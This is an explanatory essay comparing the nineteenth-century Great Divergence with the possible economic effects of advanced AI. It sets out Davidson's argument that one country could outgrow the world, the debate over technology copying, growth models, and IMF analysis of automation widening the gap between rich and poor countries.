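# Could advanced AI produce a lasting international power divergence, as industrialization did?

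## What the Great Divergence was and what the comparison with AI asks

The Great Divergence is the widening gap in income and power between the industrializing countries and the rest of the world, mainly in the nineteenth century. The name comes from a 2000 book by the historian Kenneth Pomeranz. Britain industrialized first, from the late eighteenth century, with machine-spun cotton, steam engines and cheap iron smelted with coal. Belgium, France, Germany and the United States followed over the next few decades, and Japan late in the nineteenth century. In the same period, European states conquered or came to dominate much of Asia and nearly all of Africa. Britain governed India. After losing a war to Britain in 1842, China signed a series of treaties that opened its ports to foreign merchants and capped the tariffs it could charge them.

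In January 2026 two public bodies asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could open such a gap again. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raises the question while making the Trump administration's case for American dominance in AI. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) raises it on behalf of the countries that might fall behind. Both use the nineteenth century as their model, though historians disagree about much of what happened then.

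### The size of the gap

The standard income figures come from the Maddison Project, which continues the economist Angus Maddison's work estimating national incomes over centuries. Bolt and van Zanden, the economic historians who maintain it, give every figure in 2011 US dollars, adjusted for a dollar's greater buying power in poorer countries.

| Income per person (2011 dollars) | 1820 | 1900 | 1950 | 2016 |
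|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3,306 | 7,594 | 11,061 | 37,334 |
| China | 1,070 | 972 | 799 | 12,569 |
| India | 827 | 955 | 987 | 6,125 |
| Japan | 1,317 | 2,123 | 3,062 | 37,465 |

The journalist Ben Aris, using the same project's data in *Emerging Asia overtakes the UK per-capita benchmark* (2025), put Chinese and Indian incomes in 1750 at roughly 35 to 40 percent of Britain's. By 1820 China had fallen to about a third of the British level and India to a quarter, and by 1900 both were at about an eighth. Nearly all of the nineteenth-century widening came from growth in Britain, where income per person more than doubled, while China's fell by about a tenth and India's rose slightly. In the eighteenth century, however, Chinese income per person fell by about a third, according to two independent teams whose work Bolt and van Zanden use. Chinese decline as well as British growth was therefore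 widening the gap before factories mattered much.

These estimates are rough for the early years. Bolt and van Zanden grade the 1820 figures for South Asia as low in quality and those for Western Europe and East Asia as moderate, meaning that researchers worked from indirect evidence. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, no official statistics from before 1900 fully cover national income, and scholars often infer it from wages and the size of towns. A ratio of eight to one in 1900 is high enough that even large errors would leave a wide gap. The ratio in 1750 is much easier to get wrong, and the dispute over origins depends on it.

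Manufacturing shifted between countries more than income did. In 1982, the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, and Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* reprints his estimates.

| Share of world manufacturing (percent) | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
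| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

A country can lose share without producing less if others grow faster. *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004) addresses this possibility with Bairoch's companion index of manufacturing per person, in which Britain in 1900 equals 100. Macmillan also prints this index. Between 1750 and 1900, manufacturing per person fell from 8 to 3 in China and from 7 to 1 in India, while Britain's rose from 10 to 100.

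British machines caused only part of this. India's share fell by a fifth between 1750 and 1800, when most British textile workers still worked by hand at home. Clingingsmith and Williamson trace that early loss to the break-up of the Mughal empire, which had ruled most of the subcontinent. As central authority failed, tax collectors took more from the peasants, farm productivity dropped and grain prices rose. Textile workers lived close to subsistence, so their money wages had to rise with the price of food, and Indian cloth lost its cost advantage abroad. Cheap factory cloth took over India's home market too, but only from about 1810. The price evidence fits this account, though the wage series behind it connects observations from only six years between 1637 and 1850. If the account is right, part of the effect attributed to industrialization came from a political collapse that happened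 to benefit the industrial leader.

### When it began, and why

Older histories traced Europe's advantage back to the late Middle Ages, a view Pomeranz thought Eurocentric. He argued that Britain and the Netherlands should be compared with China's richest region, the Yangzi Delta around modern Shanghai, and that the delta was as developed as either of them as late as 1800. Economic historians still use the delta for the comparison but have largely abandoned his date. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, estimate that the delta was roughly level with Britain and the Netherlands until about 1700, after which British incomes grew and the delta's went into a long decline. By the 1820s, income per person in the delta was about half that in the Netherlands. Pomeranz has since endorsed the view that the divergence began in the eighteenth century.

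Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, concluded that by 1750 the gap was too large for regional differences within China to bridge. In a later restatement, they defended a start date of around 1700 against a rival chronology, but conceded that their figures for China were less certain than those for modern Western countries. Some critics doubt that the surviving records can date China's fall at all. Van Zanden and Ma (2017) replied to one such critique in *What Makes Maddison Right*, arguing that Maddison's method was meant to keep improving on the best available estimate.

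Economic historians therefore dispute the statement, repeated in UNDP's material, that in 1800 there was "almost no income gap" between regions. Bairoch's income estimates support the statement, putting China slightly ahead of Western Europe in that year. But Bolt and van Zanden estimate income per head in 1820 at about 2,300 dollars in Western Europe, roughly 1,100 in East Asia and 900 in South and Southeast Asia. They argue that a gap of this size must predate the Industrial Revolution, and most recent work supports them. If they are right, the new technology multiplied a lead that a few countries had built up over centuries, rather than dividing regions that had been equal. That history is closer to the present, because AI is arriving in a far more unequal world than steam did. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, found that the richest countries were about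 five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950. According to Our World in Data, average incomes in rich countries today are more than fifty times those in the poorest.

Scholars agree even less about the causes. Pomeranz stressed Britain's good fortune in having coal close to its industry and colonies in the Americas that supplied cotton, sugar and timber it had no land to grow at home. Robert Allen argues that because British wages were high and British coal was cheap, machines that burned fuel to save labour were profitable in Britain when they would have lost money in France or India. Joel Mokyr gives most weight to a culture in which European scholars and craftsmen shared useful knowledge and believed that it could improve material life. Broadberry and Zhai use growth accounting, which subtracts the contribution of extra labour, skills and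 capital from growth and treats the remainder as greater efficiency. They find that efficiency rose continuously in Britain from the mid-seventeenth century and mostly fell in the Yangzi Delta under the Ming and Qing dynasties. This makes innovation central to their account, but they define innovation broadly enough to include new trade routes and the move out of farming, and their method doesn't identify what caused the changes in efficiency. Their result is therefore compatible with Allen's and Mokyr's explanations, and with much of Pomeranz's.

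These explanations have different implications for a country trying to catch up. If Allen is right, low-wage countries were sensible not to buy the early machines, and their chance came when later designs were cheap and efficient enough to be profitable even at low wages. If Mokyr is right, those countries needed people and institutions able to absorb the knowledge, and cheaper machines alone would not have helped. Pomeranz's account is the least encouraging, because no policy could have supplied conveniently located coal or the land of a second continent.

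### Income, power and persistence

Writers who compare AI with industrialization often don't distinguish a gap in income from a gap in power, but people with higher incomes don't always live in the more powerful country. In the eleventh century, the region around Kaifeng, the capital of Song China, had more than twice Britain's income per person, by Broadberry and Zhai's estimates. But in 1127 invaders from the poorer north-east captured the city. Income per person measures how well people live on average. Power over other countries also depends on how large the economy is, how much of it the government can tax and direct, and what weapons the money buys. In 1800 China did a third of the world's manufacturing, though its output per head was well under half of Britain's.

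A gap in income and a gap in power can last for different lengths of time, so persistence needs separate treatment too. The income ratios in the table are widest in 1950, when Britain had about fourteen times China's income per person and eleven times India's. By then India was independent and China had shed the treaties that Western powers had forced on it. Western powers had lost the ability to dictate terms to both countries while the income gap was still near its peak. Since then, Japan's income per person has caught up with Britain's. China's has risen to a third of Britain's, the same ratio as in 1820. India's is about a sixth of Britain's, still a lower ratio than before industrialization.

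A gap can also persist when the leading country changes. According to Bolt and van Zanden, Britain overtook the Netherlands as the most productive economy after about 1780, and the United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1880. For most Indians or Chinese, the change of leader made little difference to how far behind they were.

A lasting divergence here means a gap in power between countries that lets the leaders set terms for others and persists after the technology behind it is widely known. A country can grow much richer than its neighbours without producing such a gap, as Switzerland did.

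### From a lead to a lasting gap

To get from a lead in AI to a lasting divergence, an argument has to pass through several steps, each of which can fail.

A power divergence requires a lead, and Britain's appeared slowly. On Bairoch's index of manufacturing per person, Britain scored 10 in 1750, barely ahead of Belgium and France at 9 and China at 8, and had reached 25 by 1830.

The lead must then compound faster than other countries can copy it. In the nineteenth century, some countries were catching up with Britain while others fell further behind. By 1900 the United States had reached 69 on the index, Belgium 56 and Germany 52, and by 1913 the United States had passed Britain. Economists call the spread of technology from inventors to imitators technological diffusion. It worked well within a small group of countries but hardly at all for China and India, so the period shows no general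 rule about whether leads last.

The leader also has to turn its advantage into coercive power, the ability to make another country comply by force or by the threat of loss. British steamships on Chinese rivers in the war of 1839 to 1842 are the usual example. The leader must then use that power for extraction (taking wealth, labour or resources on terms the other country could not freely refuse) or to stop the other country from building its own industries. A leader with coercive power may choose not to use it, or may find trade more profitable.

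Finally, the gap has to outlast its original cause. By 1900 the workings of cotton mills and steam engines were no secret, and India had had railways for almost fifty years, but the gap remained.

Anyone who doubts that AI will repeat the pattern needs to show only that one of these steps would fail. But some steps can be skipped. A supplier that can cut off something essential to a country may get its way without an army. A poor country may also fall further behind in income simply because it fails to adopt a technology, without anyone coercing it. That would be a serious harm, but not yet a lasting divergence as defined above.

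The most obvious difference between AI and industrialization is pace. Britain took more than a century to go from 10 to 64 on Bairoch's index, while the Council of Economic Advisers reports that many measures of AI investment, performance and use double every few months. Growth this fast could put a leading country too far ahead to catch before others react, or it could make last year's best technology affordable to everyone.

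### The terms of the AI debate and four views of the outcome

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse them.

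Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work that people do. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that experts dispute the definition, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build AGI or something beyond it. Its paper then largely leaves AGI out of the analysis, which is a large omission given the paper's title. The paper collects estimates that AI replacing only part of human labour would raise output by about 1 to 45 percent, mostly over a decade or so. For AI that can do every human task, it cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45 percent every year. Disagreements about a second Great Divergence often stem from disagreements about which of these two kinds of AI to expect.

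Four views dominate the debate. One is that AI will speed up the research that improves AI, so the leading country's growth will keep accelerating until its economy is larger than the rest of the world's combined. Another is that the gap between rich and poor countries will widen steadily, without a runaway leader, because rich countries have the reliable electricity, skilled workers and capital to use AI sooner and more fully. On the dependence view, the danger is relying on foreign models and chips, because whoever controls the supply can withdraw it or attach conditions. On the diffusion view, rivals copy AI methods so quickly, and prices fall so fast, that no country will stay ahead long enough to dominate the others.

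Several of these could be true at once. A country might adopt AI late and also depend on a foreign supplier. Fast copying among a few rich states would do little for other countries, just as the spread of industry from Britain to Germany and the United States did little for India.

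## The view that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

The most dramatic of the four views is that one country's economy could become larger than all the others combined and keep pulling away. Tom Davidson makes the case for it in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Most discussions of the idea picture a country gaining such a lead with weapons. Davidson asks whether economic growth alone could be enough, and he leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to stop it.

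### How a lead widens

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. When two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio of their sizes stays fixed. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's today and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

Davidson expects AGI to break this pattern, provided that it comes with robots able to do physical work. A country can already spend its output on more machines, but it can't buy more people to work with them. AGI would let it buy labour in the form of chips and robots, and that labour would produce more output, which could buy still more labour. If only the numbers of workers and machines increased, the economy would grow at a fast but constant percentage rate. But a bigger economy also does more research, which makes every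 worker and machine more productive. Together, these effects would produce superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate rises over time.

Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbola:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The formula follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If k is 1/900 and two economies don't trade or copy each other's technology, one of size 30 starts out growing at 3.3 percent a year and one of size 20 at 2.2 percent.

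| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Ratio if both grew at one steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 90 | 36 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 300 | 50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

The smaller economy needs fifteen years to reach 30, the size at which the larger one began. From then on it follows the same path, always fifteen years behind, but the leader grows more in each successive fifteen-year period. In a similar example from Davidson, a country that is 50 percent larger than another is about 14 years ahead of it at today's growth rate of 3 percent a year. If growth sped up until output doubled every two years, those 14 years would amount to seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times as large as the other country.

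The formula can't hold forever, since it makes the larger economy infinite in year 30. Davidson needs it to hold only until output doubles every couple of years. He thinks doubling times of weeks may be possible at the limits of technology, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely draw on each other's workers, machines and ideas. Suppose the world consists of the economy of 30 and two economies of 20. If the two smaller ones trade with each other but not with the leader, they count in the formula as a single economy of 40, which initially grows at 4.4 percent a year. By year 15 the bloc has reached 120, so each member's economy is 60, the same size as the leader's. By year 20 the bloc has reached 360 and the leader 90, and the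 leader's share of world output has fallen from 43 percent to 20 percent.

A country can therefore be sure of outgrowing the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output, because otherwise the others can always form a larger bloc. A leader with more than half could refuse to trade and still outgrow the others, which gives it a strong bargaining position. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson doubts that it could reach half by striking clever deals with one country at a time. It couldn't credibly threaten to stop trading, because its share would then shrink towards zero. He adds that a century of trade hasn't brought it a majority.

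He thinks a lead in AI might let one country outgrow the rest of the world. He writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would put the US at about 70 percent. In a footnote, he multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, because multiplying the US share of a quarter by eight would give an impossible 200 percent. The ratio is now 1 to 3, so it would become 8 to 3, a US share of about 73 percent. The method is reasonable, since the two calculations give nearly the same answer for shares as small as Britain's.

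The analogy is weaker. In a footnote, Davidson dates Britain's rise from 1 to 8 percent of world output to between 1500 and 1900, a period that includes more than two centuries of growth before factories. Britain also ended that period with less than a tenth of world output, which is little evidence of whether any country could hold more than half. The figure of a quarter for the United States is measured at market exchange rates, and adjusting for purchasing power would lower it.

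On the other hand, the US would need only a threefold gain relative to everyone else, not an eightfold one, to produce half of world output. China, which now produces about a fifth, would need a fourfold gain, and an eightfold gain would take it to two-thirds.

A group of allies could start with a majority. Davidson's figures are 25 percent for the US, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia. They add up to 50.5 percent, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone left.

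### Breaking with suppliers, and holding allies together

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips for much of the industry. A country that cut itself off would have to recreate what these companies do. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. If the break reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, a leader that had produced most of the world's output would still do so, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about nineteen months. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to secure terms that preserved its lead.

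This reply assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. If the leader instead lost two-thirds of its output and everyone else lost half, a leader that began with 55 percent of the world economy would fall to 45 percent, and the others could then outgrow it. One that began with 73 percent would still have 64 percent. How much the leader depends on its suppliers therefore matters most when its majority is small.

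Davidson also considers whether a winning coalition would hold together. In his example, a hundred people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited into the first bloc might foresee this and refuse to join. Davidson offers several reasons why people might join anyway. People who plot coups accept a similar risk of being overthrown later. Members might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. A shared ideology, such as democracy, might unite them against outsiders without giving them a similar reason to split later. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the last two reasons the most convincing.

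But the argument about government doesn't help a coalition, which he considers the most likely winner. By his figures, the US produces 49.5 percent of the allied bloc's output, so even a slight gain on its partners would allow it to outgrow them next. European governments would have reason to consider that risk before helping to shut out China.

### Copying

Davidson worries most about the objection that technology spreads between countries. In the hyperbolic growth model, each country has to make its own discoveries, but in practice a country behind the frontier can copy discoveries made by others. China and Japan grew much faster than the US for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

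AI developers copy each other too. Davidson's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers copied and improved on American training techniques. He thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing time to answer. Foreign customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its outputs. Chips and robots are no easier to protect, since a buyer can take them apart.

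A determined government could accept the other disadvantages of acting alone, but to prevent copying, it would have to restrain its own companies. When an American firm sells a new technology to a German one, both gain. Germany also learns something about how to make the technology, which the seller has no reason to count as a loss. The US government would have to ban many such sales, making the country poorer in the short run to increase its share of the world economy later. American companies would resist, and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies.

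Another difficulty is that most of the world's machines, materials and manual labour are outside the United States, and the thinking AGI would supply is worth most when combined with them. Davidson pictures American AI systems directing workers in existing German factories to build robots. Several AI companies would compete for such deals, so the factory owners might keep most of the profit. The first robots would then be in Germany, where they would build the next generation.

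He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. A small group that seized power in the US might make such an effort, using obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. He thinks it is more likely that the US and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

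Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, thinks this overrates copying. In an online exchange with Davidson, he argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader's technology is advancing a hundred times as fast as normal, and foreign engineers take a year to dissect and reproduce a new product, the leader will have made a century's worth of progress by the time they finish. He also argued that an AI workforce would leak less than a human one, because no employee would know the secrets once AI systems did all the research, and a developer could stop its AI systems from leaking far more easily than it could stop people across a whole industry.

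Davidson agreed that spying would decline but thought that spies and hackers accounted for only a small part of diffusion. He argued that companies would still earn far more by working with factories abroad, where most of the world's industry is. Foreign engineers would also have their own AI, which should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because a copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo accepted that companies would sell and build abroad, but he pointed out that Europeans had once built factories, mines and railways in Africa and India and kept control of them.

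By the end the two had narrowed their disagreement, though both were guessing about machines that nobody has built. Davidson conceded that during a burst of very rapid AI progress, a six-month lead might be too large for reverse engineering to overcome. But he expected Germany to have AI nearly as good as America's once the burst ended. If rebuilding industry around robots then took many more years, Germany would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the two processes to overlap, with the leader controlling more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity before a rival could close a six-month gap. Davidson was unsure that factories and machines could double even every three months so early on.

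### A model that includes copying

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) tried to work out when copying would let a follower catch up with the leader. His model gives a leading bloc a head start of three to 24 months over a following bloc, then tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have.

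The most important number in the model is the effect of the gap in AI quality on its own growth. If it is negative, copying gradually closes the gap; a value of −0.14 halves it in about five years. The gap widens when the number is positive, because the leader's better AI helps it improve its AI faster than the follower can copy. Sytsma ran about 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In roughly 20 percent, the forces closing the gap prevailed. Between 39 and 62 percent reached a hundredfold income gap within twenty years, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. The effect of the AI gap on its own growth was positive in 96 percent of the runs with a hundredfold income gap.

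These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma sampled. He drew the number evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in about five out of eight runs the gap was already set to widen by itself. Of the remaining 1,500 or so runs, only 82 reached a hundredfold gap. In almost all of those, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, used the hardware to run more AI, and learned from running it how to make the AI better. The upper limit of 0.50 rests on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's speed-up in software survives copying, and Davidson and Kokotajlo dispute how strong copying is.

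In the model, the follower also catches up at the same rate however far behind it falls. In reality, a country that is further behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if the model allowed for this, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit.

Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich, using strong measures to restrict the leader's chips and hardware. These measures prevented 93 percent of the hundredfold gaps in runs where the leader's advantage in AI quality didn't widen by itself, but only 12 percent in runs where it did.

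### Whether growth would explode

Economists mostly doubt that growth will accelerate enough for this to happen soon. In a survey reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave an average probability of 14 percent to a scenario of rapid progress in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow only 3.5 percent a year, compared with 2.5 percent when no scenario was specified. The difference would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050, at 54.7 trillion dollars instead of 43.7 trillion. If no other country gained anything from AI, that would raise a US share of 25 percent of world output to about 29 percent, far short of half.

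The main theoretical reason for doubt is what the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call weak links. Producing almost anything takes many different tasks, and doing one of them faster doesn't make up for doing another slowly. If a drug takes one year to design and nine years to test, instant design shortens the process only from ten years to nine. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

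The argument draws on evidence from past automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that in key sectors of the US economy, the productivity of machines has risen, task by task, at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation contributes to growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists.

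Jones and Tonetti's projections are modest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites their estimates that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post. The post predicts at least 30 percent by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

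The two sides are closer in theory than these forecasts suggest. In the Jones and Tonetti model, as summarised in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), automation can produce explosive growth, but only once every weak link is gone. Davidson assumes that AI and robots can already do all the work, a point Jones and Tonetti expect the economy to take decades to reach. They disagree chiefly about how long the last few human tasks will take to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the last will be checking the work, and that the need for human oversight would still hold back growth even if AI did 99 percent of everything else. The paper also cites a much lower estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, a productivity gain of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. But he assumes that many tasks will be hard to automate, so his estimate has little bearing on a world with AGI.

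Other models are more favourable to Davidson. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one that he built with colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which accumulating data allows firms to automate more tasks. More data alone, or more machines alone, would produce only finite growth, but together they reinforce each other until output becomes unbounded in finite time. All these models depend on assumptions about how quickly machines can take over tasks, and economists have no past case of full automation to check them against.

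A country could also gain a majority of world output without an explosion. If the US grew at a steady 13 percent a year while everyone else grew at 3 percent, its share would rise from a quarter to half in about twelve years. But other countries would have to go without the technology that whole time, so the outcome would again depend on how quickly they could copy or buy it.

### Physical limits

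Factories, power stations and chips take time to build, however clever the designer, and this limits how fast a single company could outgrow the world. Davidson imagines an AI company with $1 trillion worth of machines and buildings and nine months before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company's stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion within those nine months. But Davidson estimates that just after AGI the doubling time would be about a year, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He thought the company would probably fail to outgrow the world. He later added that its chances were better than he had first assumed, because by the time AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, it might be able to design machines that multiplied much faster.

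AI research also has physical limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how it could run short of data, computing power for experiments and training, or human labour for the parts that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that more capable AI alone can't sustain an acceleration, and that developers must also keep reducing the computing power needed to run it, so that the same chips can support more automated researchers. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) adds that the growing energy demands of the best models may limit their ability to improve themselves.

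A more basic limit is that growth may be unable to follow a curve that, like Davidson's hyperbola, reaches infinity by a fixed date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines such curves. AI improves in rounds, as each system helps to build the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit before any given date, so growth can't become infinite by then, however much each round adds. Some rounds are long, since designing better training for a model takes months and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The paper suggests that progress might accelerate from human speed to machine speed, continue for a while at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then level off.

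The paper is about the abilities of AI rather than the output of countries, but the same reasoning applies to an economy that has to build power stations and chip factories. Steady growth would still be enough for Davidson's argument if it were fast enough. In his example of a country that is 14 years ahead, the leader ends up 128 times as large if output doubles every two years, but less than three times as large if it doubles every ten.

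Levelling off is a bigger problem for the argument. When the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, a follower 14 years behind reaches the same limits 14 years later. The follower's economy may still be smaller if it has less land and energy, but the gap due to technology disappears. The leader would have an enormous advantage for a time, but the divergence would last only if the leader used that time to secure something its rivals could not later copy.

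### Claiming resources in space

Davidson suggests that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world by using resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output up to a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. A technological lead can fade as other countries learn, but they couldn't use sunlight that the leader was already collecting.

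The leader could keep its advantage even if every country claimed space resources only in proportion to its economy. Suppose that a country has grown to 90 percent of world output when spaceflight becomes cheap. It would claim 90 percent of the solar system's resources, and would still have nine times its rivals' combined resources after they matched its technology. Proportional claims would only preserve an existing lead, since a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the resources.

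To go from 60 percent to near-total control, a country would need some advantage in being first, such as the ability to occupy the best sites and keep others away. Davidson finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle it. Other countries would have strong reasons to resist, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty. Some of them have nuclear weapons, which might deter the leader from enforcing its claims even if its economy were much larger. An attempt at such control would also conflict with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other part of space.

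## The view that uneven adoption will widen the gap between rich and poor countries

The gap between rich and poor countries could widen even without AGI or any government trying to outgrow its rivals. Companies would only have to keep automating where it saves the most money and investing where returns are highest.

### Why automation might favour high-wage countries

Five economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built the best-known model of this process and first published it in 2020. *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2022) divides the world into an advanced country and a developing one. Both make goods with workers, traditional capital such as buildings and machinery, and "robots", which here means AI and other new technologies that can replace workers. In the model, the AI revolution is a rise in the productivity of robots. The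 economists explain the results without equations in the World Economic Forum's *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* (2020).

The advanced country starts with higher productivity, so its wages are higher and its firms have more reason to replace workers. If a robot costs 10 dollars for every hour of human work it replaces, a firm that pays 30 dollars an hour will buy robots, and a firm that pays 3 dollars will not. If the cost of the robot falls to 5 dollars, the high-wage firm saves another 5 dollars an hour, while the low-wage firm still saves nothing. Robert Allen explains in much the same way why British mill owners bought machines that would have lost money in India.

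Alonso and colleagues call this the share-in-production channel, because the benefit depends on robots' existing share of production. A 10 percent rise in robot productivity adds roughly 2 percent to output in a country where robots account for a fifth of all income, but only 0.5 percent where they account for a twentieth. The result depends on robots being good substitutes for workers. If they are, firms replace more workers as robots improve, the robots' share grows, and the next improvement favours the advanced country even more.

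The investment channel can make the developing country poorer for a time. Robots need buildings, power and other equipment, so better robots increase demand for all kinds of capital, especially in the advanced country, which uses more robots. Some investors will then move money out of the developing country, but only if capital can move freely across borders. Alonso and colleagues describe this capital as flowing "uphill", from the country that has little of it to the country that has a lot. Investment in the developing country drops and its GDP falls until the transition is over.

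Only the terms-of-trade channel can do permanent damage. A country's terms of trade are the prices of its exports relative to those of its imports. Here the economists assume that robots replace unskilled workers but make skilled workers more productive. The developing country has mostly unskilled workers and specialises in goods that need them, such as clothing. The price of those goods falls everywhere when robots start making them. If clothing prices fall by 20 percent and import prices stay the same, a clothing exporter has to sell 25 percent more to pay for the same imports. Lower prices also discourage investment, so the country's GDP may end up permanently below where it started.

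The Council of Economic Advisers cites the model's estimate that the United States would gain 4.7 to 19.5 percent of GDP in the long run. The high figure applies if AI mainly replaces unskilled labour, which is also the case in which the developing country may suffer a permanent loss. The evidence for the model is limited. Alonso and colleagues found that firms use significantly more robots where wages are higher, as the share-in-production channel requires, but this doesn't show that capital will leave poor countries or that their export prices will fall.

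The assumption about unskilled workers also looks less secure than it did in 2020. Chatbots and coding tools do office work, much of which requires education. If AI mostly replaced skilled workers, the terms-of-trade argument would reverse. Rich countries' exports of software, design and professional services would become cheaper, and the countries that import them would benefit. The original worry would return if robots that can sew and assemble became cheap.

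### The loss of cheap labour as a route to growth

Low wages have been poorer countries' main advantage in world trade. In the past half-century, South Korea, Taiwan and then China used them to win export orders for simple factory goods, then used the income and experience to move on to more difficult products. Automation could close this route. If firms in a rich country pay workers 30 dollars an hour and firms in a poor country pay 3, the poor country's firms can undercut them by 27 dollars for each hour of work. Robots that do the same work for 10 dollars an hour would reduce that difference to 7 dollars, and robots at 5 dollars would reduce it to 2. The poor country would lose most of its advantage before its own firms had any reason to buy robots, because their workers would still be cheaper.

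Alonso and colleagues contrast the opportunities China had early in its development with those Cambodia and Tanzania have now. Many governments expected factories to move to countries with young, growing workforces as Chinese wages rose, but robots may take those factory jobs instead. China faces less risk because it has already moved into more advanced industries, and it may be among the countries that gain from automation.

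Office work for foreign clients offered some countries another route, and generative AI (AI that produces text, images or computer code) threatens it more directly. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI could close off a promising path to middle-class employment by replacing call-centre workers and junior staff in software, finance and business services. UNDP names Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries where workers in vulnerable industries could lose their jobs while the government lacks the money to limit the harm.

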